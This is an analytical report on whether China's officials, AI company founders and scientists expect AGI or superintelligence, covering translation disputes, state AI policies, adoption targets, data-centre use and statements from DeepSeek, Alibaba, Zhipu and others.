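# Belief in AGI and superintelligence among China's leaders, labs and scientists

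## The question, the terms and the people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build it. The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since at least 2017, but foreign analysts disagree about whether the officials behind its plans expect AGI at all, let alone soon. The disagreement matters outside China because Americans who want faster development at home often argue that China is racing toward the same goal. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, pointed out in early 2025 that the idea of a race depends on this assumption about Chinese intentions.

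The evidence is puzzling because some company leaders talk about AGI while officials write mostly about factories, hospitals and robots. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of the start-up Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the central government's main AI policy of recent years, concerns putting AI to use across the economy. Cities have a similar focus. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan up to 2030, sets headline targets of core industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 per cent for new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

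Analysts disagree about how much AGI matters to Chinese policymakers. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in Washington hold that policymakers care far more about diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and households. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues that the Party treats diffusion and frontier research as two halves of one strategy, with AGI as the long-term goal. ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic and sided with the Skeptic, at least on the evidence of early 2025. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people define AGI differently and use "China" to refer to different people. In *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian recommends clarifying both terms before asking anything else.

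### The terms

AGI is a level of ability, and superintelligence (ASI) is a higher one, at which AI far surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Scaling is a method of improving models by adding compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to largely the same design. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run the models. A person can expect AGI and still doubt that scaling will produce it.

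Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is then better at building AI itself. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in capability driven by this loop. Loss of control means AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

Not everyone in China uses these definitions. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, which is a lower bar than "essentially all". In an interview for Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), the computer scientist Zhu Songchun of Peking University gave three conditions: the system can take on unlimited tasks, can work out for itself what needs doing in a given scene, and acts from its own values instead of merely reacting to data. A chatbot that answered every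 question correctly, but only when asked, would not qualify. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which lists universality, autonomy, creativity and learning capability as features of AGI, without comparing it to humans.

The term "AGI" may mean very little in commercial use. Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and a community wiki called "Way to AGI", with over two million visitors. Hundreds of the wiki's documents explain how to build and sell AI products, but only two discuss AGI as a concept.

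### One Chinese term, two readings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means general, common or in general use, so translators have rendered the full term as both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI".

The translation affects the meaning of a clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's programme for 2026 to 2030. The clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, commits the state either to looking for a way to build human-level machines ("explore development paths for AGI") or to improving the broadly useful models that people already have ("explore development paths for general-purpose AI"). A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, took the clause to be about AGI, but when a reader objected that "general-purpose" was the better translation, the poster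 conceded that this changed things. However, the state news agency Xinhua itself uses "artificial general intelligence" in its English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), also calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

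Specialists disagree about how to translate the Chinese term, even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's translation of Yuan includes a note supporting "general purpose AI", on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also say that Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI.

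That is good evidence about researchers but weaker evidence about the Party leadership, which first used the term in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the news was full of chatbots. The term's meaning depends on context, and "general AI" is a fair neutral translation where the context leaves it unclear.

The earliest disputed text is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*), issued by China's State Council in 2017. Under the plan, China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan sets a target for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020, rising to 1 trillion in 2030. It covers applications including manufacturing, farming, medicine, courts, city management and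 national defence.

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* appears once in the plan, in a box of research topics, as the last item under "big data intelligence theory". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, renders it as "common AI". The Jamestown Foundation translates it as "general artificial intelligence" and says AGI became a state research goal with this phrase. The surrounding text supports DigiChina's reading. The drafters also used *tongyong* for general-purpose chips and common computing paradigms, which have nothing to do with human-level minds, and they attached no target or date to the disputed item. Elsewhere, under "hybrid" intelligence, a heading that includes systems with a human in the loop, they did ask for learning and thinking that would approach or exceed the human level. Even so, the plan is poor evidence that the State Council had adopted AGI as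 a goal in 2017.

Xi Jinping convened a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with city and ministry backing. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI, and in May Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The State Council published its AI+ policy on 26 August 2025, and in September Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Chongqing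 issued its AI plan on 31 July 2026.

### Four beliefs that people run together

Commentators often ask whether Chinese elites are "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines this as believing that AI able to surpass humans in essentially all relevant fields is possible, is likely within years rather than decades, and so justifies very large investment. The term combines several beliefs, and some people hold only some of them.

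Someone can believe AGI is possible without believing it is near. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, argued in 2015 that no fundamental barrier keeps machines from matching the human brain. Yet his forecasts for AGI have stayed at around 2045, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, did not rule out AGI when he said that today's most powerful AI is far from it and that we do not yet know how to get there.

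A person can believe that AI will be transformative without expecting AGI. The State Council opened its 2017 plan by predicting that AI would profoundly change human society and the world, but it was referring to AI in general. An official can expect an upheaval in industry and employment from systems with a much narrower range of abilities than a human's.

Worrying about AI's dangers is also separate from believing in AGI. In 2022 Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machine intelligence approached their own, but had lost it while that intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant the unreliability of neural networks and harms such as deepfake fraud. His example shows that people can talk of losing control without believing in truly transformative AI, though ChinaTalk's Believer may be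 right that nobody would worry about existential risk without that belief. People with long timelines can be alarmed too. Huang, who gave a date of 2045, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

### Whose words, and what they are worth

The Party and state leaders are General Secretary Xi Jinping, the rest of the 24-member Politburo, and the State Council under Premier Li Qiang. Ministries and city governments turn the leaders' phrases into grants and programmes. Founders and engineers work at start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax or at large firms such as Alibaba and Baidu. Academic scientists such as Huang, Zhu and Zhang form another group, though they are not clearly separate from the state, since some run state-backed institutes. Investors range from venture capitalists to the state banks.

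A Politburo readout, the summary that state media publish after a meeting, carries the most authority. Study sessions are two-hour meetings on a subject the General Secretary chooses, and their readouts include his own remarks. ChinaTalk counts the April 2025 readout among Xi's very few direct statements on AI. Readouts are short and formulaic, so a topic's absence from one proves little. In DigiChina's *Forum* on that session, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the readout didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It also didn't mention large language models, which the Politburo had surely heard of.

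The Five-Year Plan and the State Council's documents rank below the readouts. *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the current Five-Year Plan, states its purpose as setting out the state's strategic intent and the government's priorities. The State Council addressed its 2017 plan to every province and ministry. Such texts show what officials must work on, and only indirectly what anyone predicts. Ministry and city documents rank lower still, but they show how subordinates understood a phrase from above. ChinaTalk notes, for example, that the industry ministry grouped general AI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces in a funding round.

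Signed articles in Party newspapers and journals are harder to interpret. Some clarify policy. A couple of months after the April 2023 meeting, an article in *People's Daily* explained that general AI can do many tasks, unlike specialised AI. Others argue for a view that the leadership has not adopted. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper in February 2025 that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong". Publication shows that the editors thought a view permissible, not that it is policy.

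A founder's letter to investors or staff has no official authority, and neither does an anonymous survey of researchers. But either can be better evidence of what people believe than an official statement, depending on the pressures those people face.

Party guidelines affect everyone who speaks in public. Logogram explains that prudent people avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with them. A prominent figure may also repeat an official message without agreeing with it. Experts can speak much more freely where top-level policy is not settled. Logogram also doubts that Chinese scientists' warnings about AI are a show for foreigners, because most of the statements in question come from Chinese-language platforms, and many are speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. Scientists may still have more ordinary motives. Some may want to look like farsighted members of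 a global elite, and Zhang Bo may have a commercial motive, since he is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

Founders need money and recruits, which gives them a reason to sound certain about a grand goal like AGI. That reason has been weaker in China than it might seem, because a founder who spoke of AGI in early 2024 was not simply telling investors what they wanted to hear. Liang has complained that investors want quick returns, and the venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu was calling AGI's advocates delusional at the time. A year later, Zhu said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe.

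Chinese officials have to consider how Washington will react to what they say. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition" over AI, and ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomatic talk meant to keep American policymakers calm. The suspicion is reasonable, because US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, give Beijing a motive to play down any race. But an analyst who discounts every denial for this reason makes it impossible to refute the claim that China is racing.

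Anonymity relieves survey respondents of most of these pressures, but the results can still mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. Researchers who respond may not think as founders or ministers do, and few of them decide what the state will fund.

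## The view that AI is an industrial technology to spread through the economy

A common view among Chinese officials and executives is that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that a country gains more strength from using it widely than from being first to build the most advanced version. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. They raise output in many industries, but only after firms have changed how they work, which takes years. On this view, racing to build AGI makes little sense because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI or how much reaching it would be worth.

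Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, made a full version of this case in September 2025, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. He expects AI to redistribute power between countries, as the steam engine did when it made Britain dominant and the internet did when it gave the United States the lead in the information age. He argues that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", meaning original breakthroughs, but strong at going "from 1 to 10", meaning scaling up and selling what already exists, as it did with high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric vehicles. He therefore thinks the state should avoid pouring money into basic research and act as a customer instead, because companies will compete to improve their AI products if government departments and state-owned firms buy them. Huang wants China to stay roughly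 level with the United States in the most urgent areas but sees no need to crush it.

Huang favours spreading AI through the economy but still expects enormous change from it. He sets AI apart from high-speed rail, 5G and nuclear power, and says it may reshape even how people think.

Huang's case depends on a follower being able to stay close to the leader, which he thinks China can do. He cites DeepSeek-V2, which he says matched the best closed models at a much lower running cost, and a Huawei chip that he puts at about 90 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's older A100 when running models. But in an intelligence explosion, where AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow too fast for anyone to close, and wide use of weaker systems would do little to make up for it. The less likely someone thinks such an explosion is, the more reason they have to take Huang's advice.

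### The AI+ Opinions

The AI+ policy of August 2025 puts much of this view into practice. It is a set of "Opinions", a type of document that sets out what ministries and provinces should work on and leaves the details to them. The State Council (2025) named six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, faster discovery |
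| Industry | Smart manufacturing, crop breeding, farm drones, automated services |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, home devices and robots |
| Livelihoods | AI tutors, assisted diagnosis, elder care, job training |
| Governance | City management, public security, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI, help for poorer countries, a central role for the UN |

Under the policy, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, in support of the Party's older goal of basically achieving socialist modernisation by that year. An article on gov.cn, the central government's website, presents the policy as a key step toward "new quality productive forces",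 the Party's phrase for growth driven by technology.

Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told a Davos panel in January 2026 that the Opinions contain nothing about AGI or chips (transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*). He was right about AGI, but one clause does support breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Another calls for basic research in AI theory, work on several technical paths, new underlying model architectures, and more efficient ways to train and run models. The State Council also wants to speed up "from zero to one" discoveries in science, work that Huang thinks China does badly.

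The Opinions cover frontier research as well as diffusion, but the State Council set percentage targets and dates for adoption and not for model research. Gong's explanation was that the government understands the importance of AGI and chips but puts more emphasis on diffusion, on moving AI "from chat to product to services".

Ministries have since written more detailed versions for their own sectors. In the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies set out to have three to five general-purpose large models deeply applied in manufacturing. They also plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's summary page for the English translation.

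### What an adoption rate measures

The State Council did not say what its 70 per cent target is a percentage of. The Chinese text uses the same word, *pujilü* (普及率, roughly "rate of spread"), for both years and applies it to "new-generation smart terminals, agents and so on". This could mean the share of people or firms that use such products, or the share of devices that contain AI. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, took it to mean the adoption of AI applications in the six fields. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, points out that there is no guidance on how to measure it.

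About 250 million people in China, or about 18% of the population, were using generative AI at the end of 2024, according to 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the National Data Administration's annual report. If the target refers to people, China would need almost four times as many users within three years. A target for devices would probably be easier to meet, because manufacturers can put an AI assistant into every new phone. Officials may soon be able to count devices consistently. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics newspaper, reported that the industry ministry and other agencies had introduced national standards that define AI devices and grade their intelligence.

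Chongqing has promised rapid progress towards a target like this without publishing a starting point. In December 2025 its government said the city would pass 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the country, and 80 per cent by 2027. The city's AI plan up to 2030, issued the following July, includes a table of indicators with a target of 90 per cent for 2030 and a dash in place of the 2025 figure. Officials classed the 2030 target as "expected", which is weaker than binding. Only two of the table's thirteen indicators are binding, and both concern content control. One limits illegal information in training data, and the other sets a pass rate for what models generate.

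Even a well-measured rate would leave out most of what bears on AGI. Someone who asks a phone for the weather forecast could count as much as a factory that lets an agent run its purchasing. The rate would not necessarily rise as models became more capable, and a country could in principle reach 90 per cent with the models of 2025. The rate also would not show whether anyone's output had gone up.

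### Why diffusion suits the Chinese economy

China's workforce is ageing, and the State Council wants agents to do jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and AI to help with elder care. In the same document, it tells officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation toward fields that create jobs. At Davos, Gong said there was a shortage of five million workers with AI skills and that AI would replace some jobs. A government facing both labour shortages and the risk of job losses has more reason to want AI that fills particular gaps than a machine that can do everyone's job.

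China's manufacturing base is another reason, because it gives companies many places to try AI. Zhang Yutong, president of Moonshot, told the Davos panel that the size of Chinese manufacturing and retail lets companies build systems that work at scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that China has a sizeable advantage in robots, self-driving cars and other physical AI, because the supply chains overlap and Chinese firms can make the hardware cheaply. Gong added that new AI products could raise consumption at home, which would help China reduce its trade surplus.

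Chinese investors have also been reluctant to make long-term bets. In early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan of support over five years, but this was to cover chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models. State banks also tend to prefer mature technologies. The State Council seems to have recognised the problem, since the Opinions call for more "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return.

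That explanation was weaker by 2026. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the Davos panel that two of the year's biggest share listings in Hong Kong were by AI model companies. A shortage of compute, caused partly by US export controls, may be a more lasting reason. Zhang said Moonshot had known from its first day that it did not have "the luxury to just scale up the compute". Companies in that position pursue efficiency and wide use partly because they have to.

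### The idle data centres

People who favour diffusion often complain that China has built computing centres before finding users for them. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns* reports that the head of SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, made this criticism of rushed AI data centres. Earlier in the decade, start-ups had built centres in western China, where electricity is cheap, to serve customers in the east, but the distance caused delays that were too long for many applications. The builders had also expected state-owned firms and government bodies to become customers, but demand fell short. Many centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

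Some of the evidence for a glut of AI data centres is less relevant than it looks. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cited a state research centre's estimate that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their CPU capacity. AI models run mainly on GPUs rather than CPUs, which are ordinary processors, so the figure is weak evidence about AI centres. The market for AI computing was also growing fast. Moomoo (2024), in an article featuring Rao Shaoyang, a director of strategic development at China Telecom's research institute, put it at 19.4 billion yuan at the end of 2023.

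*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state information technology institute CAICT, found that usage varied widely between computing centres, and that those built mainly by local governments or state investors needed to deliver more value. In June 2026 Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal that high-end compute was scarce, but that most customers other than foundation model makers rarely used more than 20 per cent of their GPUs in a single line of business. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Fang's company charges by the amount of computing used, so he has a commercial reason to stress the waste, but his account is consistent with CAICT's.

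Computing power can be both scarce and wasted because training a model and using it need different equipment. CAICT's researchers say that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips, while much smaller centres are enough for adapting or running models. A half-empty centre in western China is therefore of little use to a company trying to build a frontier model.

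Someone who wanted AGI could make the same complaint about scattering chips across small centres. ChinaTalk's Skeptic took the scattering as a sign of disbelief in AGI, arguing that a convinced investor would have gathered the chips in one place. But local governments also have reasons to build data centres that don't depend on belief in AGI. Chongqing plans to expand the AI compute it can allocate from 30,000 to 150,000 petaflops between 2025 and 2030. There are also signs of more central coordination. According to RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said a reported national data-centre plan was meant to match computing, networks and electricity to demand.

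### Doubters in business

Robin Li doubts AGI on scientific grounds, because he believes nobody yet knows how to build it. If he is right, a company does better to sell what already works. Baidu has a large interest in doing so, since its robotaxi business is expanding abroad. Li Kaifu's start-up 01.AI has also moved away from building foundation models.

Tong objects to the idea of AGI itself. At Davos he said that people imagine one big supersystem, when in reality there are many types of models that serve different purposes. His customers want a good return and lower costs. This view is convenient for him because Tencent's cloud business sells access to many companies' models, but it also fairly describes how firms buy software. It does not show that a single system able to do all those jobs is impossible or far off.

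Allen Zhu was thinking as an investor when he dismissed AGI's advocates, and he also saw no point in dealing with China's generative-AI start-ups. DeepSeek later softened his view. It had shown that a Chinese company could produce a leading model with modest resources, but it had not built AGI or shown when anyone would. This suggests that Zhu's earlier dismissal rested partly on doubts about Chinese start-ups.

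The remarks by Li and Zhu date from early 2025 or before. Models have improved a lot since then, so the remarks are not good evidence of what they believe in 2026.

### One policy, several possible beliefs

Foreign commentators often cite China's focus on spreading AI through the economy as evidence that it is not racing to AGI, as Rinehart (2025) does in *China’s AI Strategy*. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the usual story of a race misleading. These commentators may well be right about China's priorities, but those are weak evidence of what people there expect AI to become.

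Officials with different beliefs about AGI could all sign the AI+ Opinions. One might expect AGI around 2050 and want to make good use of existing models in the meantime. Another might expect it by 2030 and want schools, hospitals and firms to be ready, AI companies to have revenue and data, and Chinese chips to have a market. A third might have no opinion about AGI but be responsible for economic growth, and be able to set provinces a target for AI adoption. The document is useful evidence of which view its drafters held only if officials with one of these views would have been much more likely than the others to write it.

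Interest in spreading AI through the economy can accompany ambitions for more advanced AI, including AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how Huawei, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Peking University consortium are putting AI into Wuhan's industry and commerce. The state-funded institutes involved hope that AI which learns from real surroundings will lead to AGI, so diffusion is part of their attempt to build it. Both views also appear at Moonshot. When the moderator at Davos asked Zhang about a policy that stresses diffusion and leaves out AGI, she praised China as a market for AI, while her colleague Yang Zhilin is openly committed to AGI. In the preface to CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), state researchers wrote that AI was moving from being capable to being useful and that models were starting to improve on their own through contact with the real world.

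The Opinions probably leave out AGI because of their purpose, more than because officials have a settled disbelief in it or expect it late. The State Council was telling provinces what to adopt, and they cannot adopt something that does not exist. The following March, the Five-Year Plan did include a clause on *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

The 2035 goal is better evidence, because someone who expected superintelligence by the early 2030s would probably not describe 2035 as a new stage of the smart economy without hinting that machines might by then surpass people. But the date comes from the Party's modernisation calendar, so the drafters had to write something for 2035 whether or not they had a forecast.

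Statements about AGI itself are more useful than either. Rinehart quotes an account of the 2024 session of China's legislature in which most delegates regarded AGI as distant and detached from the country's economic reality, although some had called for a moonshot the year before. This is direct evidence that most delegates expected long timelines, but delegates do not set national strategy. Xi does, and in 2025 he called for AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Like the Opinions, however, this is an instruction, and he could have given it whatever timeline he expected.

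## The view that AGI is near and large models lead to it

The founders and chief executives of several Chinese AI companies talk about AGI far more directly than officials do. They say their own engineers will help build it, mostly by improving the large models they already have. Leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have named it as a goal, but they mean different things by it. They rarely give a year, so readers usually have to infer how near they think it is from their plans for the next few years.

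### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had money and chips for AI research before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. It switched on a computer with more than a thousand high-end GPUs in March 2020, according to Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. When High-Flyer set up DeepSeek, Liang ruled out outside fundraising, a stock market listing and commercialisation. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes the company's purpose from the start as long-term basic research into AGI. High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

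Liang then dropped the rule against fundraising. In May 2026 he told prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal and that research would come before revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. Investors close to the company told Caixin that the round had reached 50 billion yuan (*DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round*, 2026). According to Sacra, Liang put in about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Investors other than the national AI fund accepted a five-year lock-up, so they cannot expect quick returns.

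DeepSeek began a hiring drive on 25 June, aiming to at least double every department. "Humanity is on the eve of AGI," the company wrote in the job advertisement (quoted in Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*). This is the closest DeepSeek has come to giving a date for AGI.

The leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, which appeared in July, gives a fuller account of Liang's thinking. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May. The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, notes that the transcript is unconfirmed, and Bloomberg had not verified it either. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round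 partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. He would have had less reason to react that way if the transcript were a complete invention, so it is probably a fair guide to his views, though not necessarily to his exact words.

Liang did not define AGI in the published exchanges, but he said he hopes it will build the next version of the model and, once it has a body, the next robot. He expects it to arrive gradually, with no critical point, though progress could become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. He sees no ceiling to scaling language models at either China's present level or America's. One investor asked whether training on human data would limit AI to what humanity already knows. Liang thought not, and cited AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that had played a move no human had ever seen.

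He does not think scaling alone is enough. He thinks the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from experience after its developers have finished training it. He said that nobody had found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not made any of them work. He expects general intelligence to follow easily once someone solves continual learning, but when an investor asked about the timeline for solving it, he did not give one.

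According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang calls world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. He leaves robots until late in the process, expecting AI that can already improve itself to solve the problems of acting in the physical world.

### Alibaba

Eddie Wu went further than Liang in a speech in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. He defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable", as translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. The Chinese news site Huanqiu gives his phrase as 确定性事件, a certain event. He said the real goal was superintelligence, which he described as intelligence that surpasses humans and improves itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called this the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence.

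Wu described three stages of development. In the first, models learn from humans by absorbing the text of the internet. In the second, which he said was under way in 2025, models use software tools and write code to pursue goals that people set. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI, because agents that write their own programs could in theory solve problems of any complexity. In the third stage, models improve themselves and surpass humans.

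Wu gave two conditions for the third stage. The first is that AI must have direct access to raw data from the physical world, because it now learns mostly from human summaries. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's model. With only customer surveys, AI has little more information than the managers do, but with all the underlying data from the vehicles, it could design a car that people would never arrive at through discussion. The second condition is that AI must be able to teach itself. Wu expects models to build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data and upgrade their own architecture, while every interaction with the world adjusts their parameters.

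It is unclear where AGI fits in this scheme. According to Zhang (2025), the stages Wu gave in Wuzhen that November were intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence. If the middle stage is the same in both speeches, the world had already entered the AGI stage by Wu's account. Yet he had said in Hangzhou that the agents of the time mostly handled short, standardised tasks, which is far from matching humans across essentially all cognitive work. He also described the goal of AGI as freeing people from 80 per cent of routine work, which a system could do while remaining worse than people at other work.

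Alibaba is spending 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said more would follow. He expects the energy consumption of the company's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032. He linked these investments to the arrival of superintelligence. However, Alibaba rents computing power to other companies and would want more data centres even if it expected only strong demand for ordinary AI. Wu's forecast that the world may end up with just five or six "super AI cloud" platforms is also a sales argument for Alibaba's. Forrester's *Alibaba Cloud's Path To AI Native* acknowledges that superintelligence may be a distant goal but calls the company's approach to the cloud practical.

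### Zhipu

Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, co-founded Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In July 2026 he wrote to staff that the company would invest in frontier research for the next two years and "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications", according to *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026). He described AGI as the point when AI captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence".

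This is a far higher bar than Wu's. No person combines the abilities of the best surgeons, physicists, novelists and engineers, so a machine that did would surpass every individual human. It would also come close to what others call superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), for example, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Tang's use of "AGI" could therefore mislead readers into thinking he is aiming for nothing beyond AGI as others define it.

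Zhipu's chief executive argued in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI has no single authoritative meaning and is likely to be achievable if people define it concretely and reasonably. Zhipu could meet such a definition many years before it met Tang's. The two-year plan doesn't settle the timing either, since it sets how long the company will put research first and includes no promise of AGI at the end.

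Zhipu's recent work suggests that it still expects a lot from existing models. *GLM-5.3*, a model card, states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Zhipu reports a 50 per cent improvement on its own coding test and says that the model's hacking abilities developed faster than the company had expected. A company's own test is weak evidence of the size of the gain, but if developers can get this much more out of the same base model, they have less reason to think that they need a new design.

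### From many copies to superintelligence

Some people expect superintelligence soon after AGI, even if the first AGI is no cleverer than an ordinary professional, because software can be copied. In Yicai's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu write that cloud computing could start millions of AGI systems at once and join them into networks. They list this as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling, new architectures and recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues give the same four.

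If the number of AGI copies running grew tenfold each year and reached 100 million after five years, it would have started at 1,000. There would be 10,000 copies after one year and a million after three.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. They warn that each number is uncertain. If investment stopped growing, they would still expect the cost of computing a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, 1,000 copies of an AI system would become about a million after five years, compared with 100 million at tenfold.

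The estimate of 100 million also depends on assuming that each copy keeps needing the same amount of compute and that its owners use their new chips to run copies. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems may need much more compute, and that developers may use a large share of any new capacity for research instead.

Running many copies of a human-level system isn't enough for superintelligence. Vietnam's population of about 100 million can't make discoveries 100 million times as fast as one person. The copies would have to divide the work into parts that they could do at the same time, which is easier in a search for a mathematical proof than in a year-long medical trial. They would also have to catch one another's errors, and copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. However, they could exchange information much faster than people in a large organisation, and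 they wouldn't need to sleep. Yang and An expect that simply adding compute could soon bring diminishing returns in open-ended scientific work. If they are right, a country might have millions of human-level systems for years without superintelligence.

### MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent

MiniMax defines AGI as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests". A machine passes the original Turing test if a judge exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Xue (2026), a vice-president of MiniMax, said in a Shanghai talk that the company extends this idea to images, video and sound, and has built models for each since it was founded in early 2022.

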